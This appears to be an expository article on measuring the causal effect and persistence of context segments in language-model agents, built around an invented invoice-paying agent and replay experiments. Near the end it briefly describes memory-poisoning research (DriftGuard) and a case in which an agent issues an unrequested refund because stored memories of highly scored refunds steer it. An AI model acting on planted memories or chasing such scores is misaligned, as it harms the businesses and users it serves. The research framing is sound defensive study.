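# Causal importance and persistence of context in language model agents

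## What an agent carries from turn to turn

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a search or sending a payment, reads the result, and then chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Everything the model reads before a given choice is its context, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many passages enter the context during a long task. Some determine a single action and then drop out, while others stay for hundreds of turns and have almost no effect on what the agent does. How long a passage has stayed, or how much it once mattered, can therefore be a poor guide to whether to keep it.

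Take an invented agent that pays a small company's supplier invoices. It meets four segments, a segment being any marked-off piece of what the agent reads:

- (A) An account number in a tool result. The agent uses it for one payment, and the software then clears the result.
- (B) A stored note from an earlier session: the user prefers metric units.
- (C) The user's instruction "never pay more than $5,000 without approval".
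- (D) A mistaken remark, in an email the agent opens, about the currency in which a supplier bills. The user soon deletes the email from the conversation, but by then the agent has copied the remark into its plan file.

### One turn of the loop

The model keeps nothing from its last request, so the program around it begins each turn by resending the system prompt, project files, and all earlier messages and tool results, along with anything new. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this program the harness and distinguish it from both the model and the environment where actions take effect.

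Stored text reaches the context by several routes. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Memorix* that a harness inserts some rule files in full before the loop starts. A rule file in a subdirectory takes effect only once the agent opens something under that directory, and ordinary files enter only when the agent reads them with a tool. For the invoice agent, the approval limit comes from the user's first message, the metric note from the memory store, and the account number and currency remark from tool results.

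Next the model reads the context and produces an action. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) writes this step as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at turn $t$, $\pi_\theta$ the model with its fixed weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{I}$ the system instruction, $o_t$ the current observation and $m_t$ the memories fetched for this turn. (The conversation so far has no symbol of its own, so $o_t$ has to cover it.) The sign $\sim$ means that the action is a random draw from a probability distribution. A segment can therefore matter by making an action likelier, without ever making it certain.

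Suppose an agent has to make a payment. The model emits a structured tool call with the account number and the amount as arguments. The harness intercepts the call, runs the payment tool and appends the bank's confirmation to the context. The next request contains everything the last one did, plus the call and its result. InfoQ (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the loop stops once the model returns a final message for the user.

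One pass through this loop is a turn. Usage varies between papers, which matters when comparing durations. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses "call" for a single pass and "turn" for everything from a user's request until control returns to the user.

Because every turn re-sends the history, the total input grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds $k$ tokens, the $n$-th request contains about $nk$ tokens, and the first $n$ requests together contain about $kn^2/2$. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report this quadratic growth in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* for agents that loop over tools. In Microsoft's production traces, Arya and colleagues found that the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the 30th call. Only the longer sessions reach that many calls, since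 the median session in the Deep Research application has 13. *DualPath* (2026), a proposal for storing model caches on disk, describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of turns and contexts of up to a million tokens. Every model has a maximum context length, and OpenAI warns in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that an agent making hundreds of tool calls for one user request could exhaust it.

### What stays, and what ends its stay

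The agent state is everything outside the model's weights that one turn passes to later turns: the context text, the key-value cache, stored memories and files. Zhu and Cai caution that conversation context, episodic memory, a resumable task record and a learned skill are not interchangeable kinds of persistence. The difference matters in practice for the invoice agent because different events erase each part of its state.

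The context grows until something shortens it, and clearing is the mildest way to do that. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents a setting that makes the server start removing the oldest tool results once the prompt passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default). It keeps the three most recent tool uses and leaves a placeholder for each removed result. By default, the model's tool calls remain visible, so the account number disappears from the lookup result but stays in the payment call as an argument. The company's own application also still holds the full history, so anyone who reports when the account number disappeared has to specify which copy they mean.

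Compaction removes more of the context. Usually, a model summarizes the older history, and the harness replaces that history with the summary. In Anthropic's worked example, a context approaching 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that produces an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. The item carries state forward in fewer tokens, and the developer can set the token count that triggers compaction.

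Whether the approval limit survives compaction depends on where the user put it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes documentation under which compaction keeps all earlier user messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. Under that rule, a limit typed by the user survives intact. In Claude Code, the limit survives if the user wrote it in the project's instruction file, because the harness reloads that file from disk after compaction. If the limit was only in the conversation, it survives only if the summary includes it, and Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

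The key-value cache stores results the model computed while processing earlier tokens. For each token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it scores that token against the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values in proportion to the scores. An earlier token's key and value do not depend on later tokens, so a server can store them and reuse them on the next turn. In the Deep Research traces, about 80% of context tokens came from the cache.

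Storing the keys and values for a long context takes a lot of memory. Microsoft's production models are confidential, so Arya and colleagues based their estimate on the published layout of Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, each made up of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. That makes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or roughly 22 GB for a context of 68,000 tokens.

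An agent can reuse cached computation only from the beginning of the context. In Claude Code, the match must be exact, a change anywhere forces recomputation of everything after it, and no file or segment is cached separately. How long a segment's cache entries last therefore depends on what comes before it. The approval limit is near the top, so its entries can be reused turn after turn, whether or not any invoice comes near the limit. Chang and colleagues measured cache hit rates of up to 99% in applications that only append to their history, and of 1% or less in one that rebuilds its context at each step.

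Cache entries also expire. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, entries on its API last five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts that period. Servers also evict entries when memory runs short. Arya and colleagues simulated this on recorded traffic. When memory could hold a tenth of the busiest hour's demand, evicting the least recently used session forced 63% of Deep Research calls to recompute their context.

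Eviction of this kind adds delay and expense but does not change the text. Chang and colleagues class the cache as performance state, which a server can discard and rebuild by reading the history again. By contrast, *StepKV* (2026) presents a compression method that keeps only some of the cache entries from an agent's run, within a fixed budget. If the server does not recompute the dropped entries, the model can no longer attend to the corresponding tokens. The transcript still contains those tokens, so a log of the text alone would not show the loss.

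Memories and files are stored outside the context. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the store is a directory of files. The model requests operations such as view, create, replace and delete, and the developer's application carries them out. A stored note can affect an action only once it is in the context, so a retrieval step selects a few memories and places them there for the current turn. Some systems search for the notes most similar to the current request, and others let the agent open files by name. *From Storage to Experience* writes retrieval as $m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole store and $m_t$ is the retrieved part.

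There can be a wide gap between what an agent has stored and what reaches the turns where it is needed. Zhang and colleagues linked 19 histories of past work to 48 later tasks and measured how much of the shared memory reached every related task at the first attempt. The best retrieval system they tried delivered 79%, and the weakest 58%.

A stored note lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it, or until it expires. Anthropic advises developers to periodically delete memory files that haven't been read for a long time. The metric note would survive this as long as the agent opens it at the start of each session, no matter how little it helps the agent pay invoices.

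Files generally outlast the run that wrote them. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs agents as ordinary operating-system processes. When a process ends, its context and intermediate computations are lost, but the filesystem remains. Chang and colleagues classify an agent's file changes as something a system cannot lose without breaking the task, whereas it can lose the cache and still continue.

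Copies make deletion unreliable in both directions. When a user of Claude Code edits a source file that the model has already read, the old copy in the conversation stays as it was. The invoice agent has the reverse problem. The email with the currency mistake is gone from the conversation, but the plan file still contains the mistake, and the next time the agent opens the plan the error re-enters the context as part of the agent's own notes, possibly with nothing to mark where it came from. (The payment itself lies in the bank's records, outside the agent state. Deleting text will not call it back.)

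### Taking a segment out

A removal test directly measures whether a segment affected the agent's actions, which this bookkeeping cannot show. The test deletes or neutralizes the segment and compares what the agent does with and without it. Because actions are sampled randomly, one run of each version is weak evidence, so the test should compare how often each action occurs over many runs.

Zhang and colleagues provide a small example, although they designed their experiment to compare ways of delivering the same rules to coding agents. They set nine tasks, each tied to one rule in a shared rule file, and ran each task four times per condition. The coding agent Aider followed an indentation rule in all four runs with the file in the context and in none without it. It obeyed a ban on `os.system`, a Python function that runs shell commands, in all four runs even when the file was absent. It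 failed to follow a rule about writing tests first in all eight runs, with or without the file. Four runs per condition can reveal only large differences, such as these. Because the three rules came in the same file, presence in the context alone cannot explain why their effects differed. The `os.system` result is also specific to its task, and the ban might matter a good deal on a task where the model would otherwise use that function.

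The same test applies to the invoice agent. If the tester removes the account number just before the payment, the agent cannot fill in the call. Without the metric note, it would presumably pay exactly as before. Removing the approval limit changes nothing on a small invoice but could change what the agent does with a large one. The effect of removing the currency remark depends on when the tester removes it. If the tester deletes it just before a later payment, the plan file still contains the mistake. If the tester keeps it out from the moment it would have arrived, the agent never writes the mistake down.

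We can therefore ask whether any segment changed this action, and how long the segment lasts, or its influence if the text is gone. Answering one question does not answer the other. An invented story can only make this plausible, and measurements are needed to show it.

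## Defining effect on an action and duration in state

Both properties compare what an agent did with what it would have done otherwise, so each definition has to specify the alternative run. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, write the agent loop as two equations that make this easier:

$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U^A_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U^S_t)$$

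$S_t$ is the agent state at turn $t$, and $A_t$ is the action. Their state also includes the model's weights, which stay fixed here. The two $U$ terms represent randomness in sampling the model's words and in the environment. State and chance together produce an action, which changes the next state. A segment can therefore affect a later action either by remaining in the context the model reads or by having earlier changed something that remains there.

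### Four measures

The effect of a segment $x$ on an action $a$ at turn $t$ is

$$e_t(x,a) = P(A_t = a \mid s_t) - P(A_t = a \mid s_t \setminus x)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's actual state at that turn, and $s_t \setminus x$ is that state without $x$. A positive value means the segment made the action more likely. Repeating a removal test many times on that single turn estimates $e_t$.

The total effect goes further back. If $t_0$ is the turn at which the segment enters, then

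$$T_t(x,a) = P(A_t = a \mid x \text{ enters at } t_0) - P(A_t = a \mid x \text{ kept out at } t_0)$$

Both probabilities come from full replays that start at $t_0$, with the agent making a new choice on every turn. In the second set of replays, the agent never reads the segment, so it can't copy it or act on it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent run as a causal model and defines five interventions on it, one of which edits the history at a chosen step and lets the agent make every later decision again. The tester measures $T_t$ by making this edit at $t_0$ and running the agent to turn $t$, and measures $e_t$ by making the edit at turn $t$ and stopping after one choice.

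Residency, $R(x)$, is the number of turns on which the segment's own text or cache entries are in the agent state. Influence duration is

$$L(x) = \max\{t : |T_t(x,a)| > c_t\} - t_0 + 1$$

where $c_t$ is the largest difference that chance would plausibly produce between replays with nothing changed. If the total effect never exceeds $c_t$, the duration is zero. The formula counts from the segment's arrival to the last turn on which it makes a detectable difference, including silent turns in between. On a turn with no payment, there is no payment probability for a segment to change.

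All of this depends on what counts as the same action. Pona and colleagues argue against comparing actions word by word. Their example is a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. For the invoice agent, $a$ should be a description such as "pays this supplier in euros", since the model can write that payment as several slightly different tool calls.

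### Present, recoverable, used

People use "persistence" for at least three things: the segment's text is still in the state, its information can still be recovered, or later actions still differ because of it. Residency measures the first and influence duration the third. The second falls between them. For example, anyone reading the transcript could recover the account number left behind in the payment call, but we can't tell from this whether it affects anything the agent does next.

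Research on the internals of language models had the same gap several years ago. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a method in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal numbers. If the probe does well, the information is recoverable. Belinkov's main objection is that, because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success doesn't show whether the model uses the information. He cites an experiment that gave a property the same value in every training example, which made it useless for the model's task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

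In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT to test directly whether the model uses it. BERT is an early language model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions in BERT's internal numbers that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

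Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Probes for broad part-of-speech categories reached 92%, against 32% for guessing, and erasing those categories cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information rather than from general damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not reliably predict how much the model depended on a property.

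A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the conditions tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in layers earlier than the one they tested.

Asking the invoice agent a question such as "Which units does the user prefer?" is equivalent to using a probe. If the agent answers "metric", the stored note is recoverable. Finding out whether the note affects payments requires removing it and checking whether the payments change.

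### The invoice agent over 100 turns

Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section runs for 100 turns and a tester estimates total effects on its payments. All figures are invented.

The account number (A) is in the context only on turns 20 to 22. It raises the probability of the right payment on turn 20 from 0.02 to 0.97, and no other payment needs it. The metric note (B) and the approval limit (C) are in the context from turn 1 to turn 100. The note has no measurable effect on any payment. The limit affects only the payment on turn 60, when an invoice exceeds it, and lowers the probability of paying without approval from 0.90 to 0.03. The agent reads the mistaken remark about currency (D) in an email on turn 4 and copies it into the plan file on turn 5. The email is no longer in the context by turn 8. When the tester replays the run from turn 4 without the remark, the probability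 of paying in the wrong currency changes by 0.80 on each of three later payments, at turns 30, 55 and 90.

Peak effect is the largest total effect on any one payment, ignoring sign. For A this is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95, and for C it is 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. The average is the sum of the changes divided by 100 turns, which for D is 3 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.024.

| Segment | Peak effect | Average effect per turn | Residency (turns) | Influence duration (turns) |
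|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: account number | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 3 | 1 |
| B: metric note | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C: approval limit | 0.87 | 0.0087 | 100 | 60 |
| D: currency remark | 0.80 | 0.024 | 4 | 87 |

No two columns give the same order. By peak effect the order is A, C, D, B. By average it is D, A, C, B. Residency puts B and C level at the top, followed by D and then A, so the segment with the biggest single effect comes last and the one with no effect comes joint first. Influence duration gives D, C, A, B. (Some of this depends on the counting rule. If duration meant only the number of payments changed, D would score 3 and A and C would tie at 1.)

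The columns also don't say whether a change was welcome. A's 0.95 is a correct payment, while D's three changes are errors.

The choice to use total effects matters most for D. If the tester had only removed segments just before each payment, D would have scored zero on all three, the same as the metric note.

### Copies, and direct and indirect effects

The remark in the email caused the error. But even if the email were still in the conversation at turn 30, deleting it then would change nothing, because the agent would still get the mistake from the copy in the plan file.

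Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines total, direct and indirect effects, which we can use to describe an effect on an action. In one of his examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect of giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with the drug, while withholding the drug itself.

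In the invoice case the remark plays the part of the drug and the plan file that of the aspirin. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent pays in the wrong currency at turn 30 and 0 otherwise. A subscript 1 means that the remark arrived and 0 that it was kept out, and $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ are the plan files the agent would write in the two cases. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are then

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E(Y_{1,Z_0}) - E(Y_0), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E(Y_{0,Z_1}) - E(Y_0)$$

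Suppose the agent uses the wrong currency with probability 0.85 if the remark arrived and 0.05 if it didn't. To measure the direct effect, we let the remark arrive but give the agent the plan file it would have written without the remark. By turn 30 only the plan file would still contain the mistake, so the probability is 0.05 and the direct effect is zero. To measure the indirect effect, we withhold the remark but give the agent the plan file it would have written with the remark. The probability is then 0.85, so the indirect effect is 0.80, which equals the total effect.

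The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but Pearl shows that this is guaranteed only in linear models. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works for them only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. An agent would be in this position if its plan file said only "use the currency in the supplier's email" and the email were still in the context. The sum can also exceed the total. If the email and the plan file were both present and either was enough on its own, the direct effect, the indirect effect and the total would each be 0.80.

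A different split is always exact. It follows from one of Pearl's theorems, and it uses the removal test in place of the natural direct effect:

$$E(Y_1) - E(Y_0) = \big[E(Y_1) - E(Y_{0,Z_1})\big] + \big[E(Y_{0,Z_1}) - E(Y_0)\big]$$

The left side is the total effect. The first bracket is the effect on an action, as defined at the start of this section, averaged over runs. It compares the real run with one in which the remark is removed just before the action and the plan file stays as the agent wrote it. The second bracket is the indirect effect. If removing a segment just before an action doesn't change the action, but replaying the run without the segment does, the segment must influence the action through something that earlier turns left behind.

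The two parts can also have opposite signs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author draft that works only with artificial chains of steps, gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In one of the paper's worked chains, the direct effect is −0.10, the effect through a later step is +0.40, and the total is +0.30. A total effect near zero could therefore be the sum of two sizeable effects that cancel.

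Cleaning up after D requires finding the copy, which could be hard because the agent may have reworded the remark, and a search for the email's text would then miss it. The agent's later actions can also create more copies. The wrong payment at turn 30 adds a confirmation in the wrong currency to the conversation, which could mislead the agent at turn 55 even if someone had corrected the plan file by then. Replaying from turn 4 without the remark measures its total effect without the need to find the copies, but doesn't show where they are.

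### Occasions that may never arise

The table looks back over a finished run. Someone deciding what to keep has to look forward, and for a segment that matters only on certain occasions the relevant quantity is

$$\text{expected effect} = q \times e$$

where $q$ is the probability that an occasion arises in the period ahead and $e$ is the effect when it does. This is ordinary probability: if no occasion arises, the segment changes nothing. If one session in five brings an invoice above the approval limit, the limit's expected effect per session is 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.174. At turn 23 the account number has already done its work. Unless the agent might pay that supplier again, $q$ is close to zero, and so is the expected effect, despite the 0.95 in the table. (A stored note needs one more factor, the chance that retrieval brings it into the context when the occasion comes.)

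Averaging over turns hides this. C's average is 0.0087, slightly below A's 0.0095 and close enough to zero that many tests would miss it. If the tester deletes the limit on 10 of the 100 turns, chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that turn 60 isn't among them. All ten tests would then show no effect, and the limit would look as useless as the metric note. Replaying the same ten turns more times would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

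It is much better to test the limit on an invoice that exceeds it, inventing one if necessary. *ConMem* (2026) uses this approach to decide whether a memory is worth storing. For each candidate, a model writes three future requests. The memory should make a material difference to the answer in the first and be irrelevant in the second. The third contains a condition, such as a different person or an updated fact, that would make using the memory a mistake. A test like this estimates $e$. Estimating $q$ requires other data, such as records of past sessions, because one request of each kind doesn't show how often such requests will come.

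Neither factor measures how much harm an action could do. Paying a large invoice without approval presumably does more harm than choosing an odd file name, and a company comparing the two would want to multiply the expected effect by the harm.

### Runs that differ by chance

The discussion so far has assumed that the probabilities are known, but a tester has to estimate them from replays. Two replays can differ even when the tester changes nothing.

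The obvious source of randomness is sampling, since the model draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes it take the highest-scoring token every time, which should remove the randomness but usually doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison (2025), attributes this mainly to varying server load, which changes how many requests are processed together. The grouping slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic, and a rounding difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Mahale relays the paper's finding that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

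One different token can be enough to change what an agent does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median first difference was at token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked inside a single file and failed the task, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved it. None of these agents compacted their history, so the study does not show how much variation compaction would add.

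Repeated runs of an agent may diverge immediately rather than drift apart gradually. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gave clinical agents identical cases several times, and in three of four test conditions the median first difference between runs was at the first action.

If a tester replays the invoice run once without the metric note and the agent does something different at turn 40, the tester has therefore learned almost nothing. The comparison needs a control group of unchanged replays. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped recorded coding runs partway through, rebuilt the environment, and continued each run with either a different model or the same one. Even when the same model continued at temperature zero with nothing changed, 50–53% of continuations departed from the original run for one model and 90–96% for the other.

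Runs switched early to the larger model differed from the originals by 0.94 on average, on a scale where 0 means identical commands and 1 means entirely different ones. Unchanged continuations already differed by 0.67, so the switch accounts for only 0.27. Early switches to the smaller model differed by 0.90, compared with 0.23 for unchanged continuations, which leaves 0.66 for the switch. I would trust the study's design more than these particular numbers, because it is a small pilot with two models that solved almost none of the tasks, and it compares exact command text, so harmless rewording counts as a difference.

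Without such a floor, similar results are hard to interpret. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen option at the first step and found that the original and altered runs picked the same page element in only 28% of pairs one step later. Some of the mismatch must come from the removal, because the agent could no longer make its first choice. The results table has no row for pairs of unchanged runs, so readers can't tell how much. By that point the two runs were often on quite different pages, which is a reason to compare the invoice agent's replays by occasion ("the third invoice from this supplier") and not by turn number.

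Overall success rates can make chance variation look smaller than it is. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations twice each on the same 50 tasks. In six of them, the number of tasks solved changed by only 1 to 3 between runs, while between 2 and 7 tasks flipped in each direction between solved and unsolved. Claims about influence duration concern individual actions, so these flips matter more here than the totals.

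The control has to be a group of unchanged replays rather than the one recorded run. Suppose the agent makes a certain payment half the time, and made it in the recorded run. If we replay from an early step that has nothing to do with the payment, the probability of payment is 0.5, compared with 1 in the record, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect of −0.5. Shah points out this problem, and Mahale works through a four-step chain in which a step with no connection to the outcome gets the same score, −0.50, as the step that decides it. Both resample a decision without changing anything else, so their intervention is the same as an unchanged replay, and there is no separate control to compare it with. Removing a segment changes the context, so a tester can compare a group of replays that keep the segment with a group that omit it.

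Smaller effects take more replays to detect. If the agent makes a payment half the time and the tester runs 20 replays in each group, chance alone produces a gap of 0.31 or more between the groups about one time in twenty. D's effect of 0.80 is well above that. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, the tester would need roughly 1,600 replays in each group. The table's zero for the metric note therefore means that any effect was too small to detect with this many replays.

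Another option is to hold chance fixed. A program can pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If it saves those random numbers, it can reuse them in the altered run. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tried this with an agent that configures a simulated wireless network, and also estimated the randomness in the network itself. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted throughput was 0.15 when they reused the randomness and 0.28 when they ran the system afresh. They measured error against a rerun of the network with the same random seed. This somewhat favours reusing the randomness, but it is also what "all else held fixed" means.

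Reusing the random draws has limits too. It requires control over the sampler, and Shah notes that some current hosted models don't even accept a temperature setting. Once the two contexts differ, the same random number can pick different tokens. In Mahale's chain, the deciding step scores exactly zero on about one run in ten because its direct and indirect effects cancel, so a zero from a single matched pair is weak evidence that a segment did nothing.

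Influence duration is especially prone to false alarms because it depends on the *last* turn above the threshold. Suppose the tester checks the metric note on all 100 turns, with a threshold that chance exceeds 5% of the time. If the turns were independent, at least one false alarm would be almost certain, and there would be a 64% chance of one in the last 20 turns. A false alarm that late would give the note an influence duration of more than 80 turns even if it had no effect. The threshold $c_t$ therefore has to be stricter when more turns are checked. Gonuguntla makes such a correction for four comparisons, and a 100-turn run would need a much larger one.

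## Removing a passage and replaying one action

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can give the model a context followed by the action from the recorded run, and compute how likely the model was to take that action. This needs only one pass through the model and no sampling, so it takes less compute than replaying the turn many times. A tool call consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. That product is often tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, which is 0 for an action with probability 1 and more negative for less likely actions.

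### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use log-probabilities to explain an agent's actions even when nothing has visibly failed. In their opening example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. The log shows no error and the customer may well be pleased, but the business has paid a refund to someone who only asked a question. The researchers trace the refund to a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high scores.

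Their method cuts the recorded run into components, each of which is one observation or one action. A component can be a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a piece of the agent's reasoning. They show the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and each time record the log-probability of the final action $a_T$:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

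The gain $g_i$ is the credit that component $C_i$ receives. Here is how this might look for the invoice agent's payment at turn 20, with invented figures and natural logarithms:

| Newly revealed component | Probability of the payment | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.0001 | −9.21 | |
| Invoice | 0.02 | −3.91 | 5.30 |
| Lookup result with the account number | 0.97 | −0.03 | 3.88 |
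| Agent's remark that it will now pay | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The invoice gets more credit than the account number, although it raised the probability by only 0.02 and the account number raised it by 0.95. This is because a gain in log-probability measures the factor by which the probability grew, which was 200 for the invoice and about 49 for the account number. Ranking passages by this gain can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the action, which is measured as a difference between probabilities.

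Next, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside the components with the highest gains. Let $C$ be the history up to and including such a component, and $s$ one of its sentences. They compute

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s), \qquad \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C)$$

and add the two. Drop is high if the action becomes unlikely without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence on its own makes the action about as likely as the whole history does.

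Suppose the lookup result has two sentences, one giving the account number and one saying that somebody last checked the details in March. Removing the account number sentence lowers the probability of the payment from 0.97 to 0.02, a drop of 3.88 in natural log probability. When that sentence is shown alone, the probability is 0.10, so its hold is −2.27 and its total is 1.61. Removing the March sentence lowers the probability only to 0.96, a drop of 0.01 in log probability. When that sentence is shown alone, the probability is 0.00001, so its hold is −11.48 and its total is −11.47.

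When we add the formulas, the term for the full history cancels:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s)$$

The combined score compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This presumably favours sentences that contain the content of the action, such as an account number, over sentences that matter only in combination with others, such as a rule about which invoices need approval.

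Qian and colleagues tested the method on only nine trajectories, all produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and scored them with the same model. They built eight of the cases themselves and took the ninth from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for agents. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94.4% of the time using both drop and hold, and 83.3% of the time using a standard leave-one-out score, which uses only the drop. These percentages match 17 and 15 hits out of 18, so the difference may be only two hits. Agreement with readers also can't show that the method finds influences readers would miss.

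In the GAIA case, the agent had to name a country connected with an article in a library catalogue, and it wrongly answered Belarus. The first page of search results was the highest-scoring component, and the title of an article on Belarusian history scored highest within that page. Nothing on the page tied the article to the question. Later sentences in which the agent wrote that it still hadn't identified the country also scored fairly high, but it still answered Belarus.

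The comparison included *ContextCite* (2024), which removes several sources at a time. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite deletes random subsets of the context and records how the probability of the response changes. It then fits a linear model to these results using Lasso, which pushes small weights to zero. Each source's weight is its score. On the nine trajectories, ContextCite's top-ranked sentence was correct as often as the leave-one-out method's.

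### Influence through the agent's own words

In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, an agent monitors a parcel delivery. The user reports heavy rain, and the agent updates its stored record of the weather and the risk, then redirects the parcel from the front door to the garage. The agent's own update is the component with the highest score. This is reasonable as an account of what immediately preceded the decision, but the agent wrote the update because of the user's report.

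Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE for following such chains. It starts from any existing technique for scoring how strongly each earlier sentence influenced a sentence the model generated. The usual practice is to keep the scores for the prompt and discard the scores for the model's own earlier output. CAGE keeps both. For each generated sentence it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1. The results fill a table $A$, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of influence on sentence $i$ that comes directly from sentence $j$. Total influence is then

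$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the routes that pass through one other sentence, and so on. The sum ends because a sentence can only influence later ones.

Suppose an agent makes a payment in the wrong currency, and 0.8 of the influence on the payment comes from a sentence in the agent's plan and 0.2 from the user's request. Of the influence on the plan sentence, 0.9 comes from an email and 0.1 from the request. The email's share of the influence on the payment is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the request's share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If we counted only direct links, the email's share would be 0.

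Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and checked whether credit was spread fairly evenly over the sentences needed for the answer. CAGE improved this in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With deletion-based scores on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the proportion of needed sentences that received a suitable share of credit rose from 26% to 44%. When they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, the probability of the original output fell faster with CAGE's ordering in every comparison.

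CAGE calculates its shares from scores, without rerunning anything, so 0.72 in the example doesn't mean that removing the email would lower the probability of the payment by 0.72. Setting negative scores to zero also hides the influence of passages that made the action less likely. If the invoice agent made a large payment despite the approval limit, CAGE would record no influence from the limit.

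Agents pose a further difficulty because Walker and Ewetz worked with single responses to fixed prompts. The invoice agent writes the currency remark to a file and later reads it back as a tool result. CAGE only adds incoming links to text that the model generated, so tracing back to the original remark would stop at the tool result unless someone linked that result to the earlier write.

### Neutralizing one memory and running on

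Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, rerun the agent instead. They study stored memories that lead an agent astray, whether an attacker planted them or they are just misleading. They restore the state saved just before an action and have a language model rewrite one of the retrieved memories, removing suspected harmful instructions and keeping the harmless facts. The original and altered runs both continue to the end, including tool calls, from the same saved environment and with the same random seed. They do this three times for each memory and take a majority vote.

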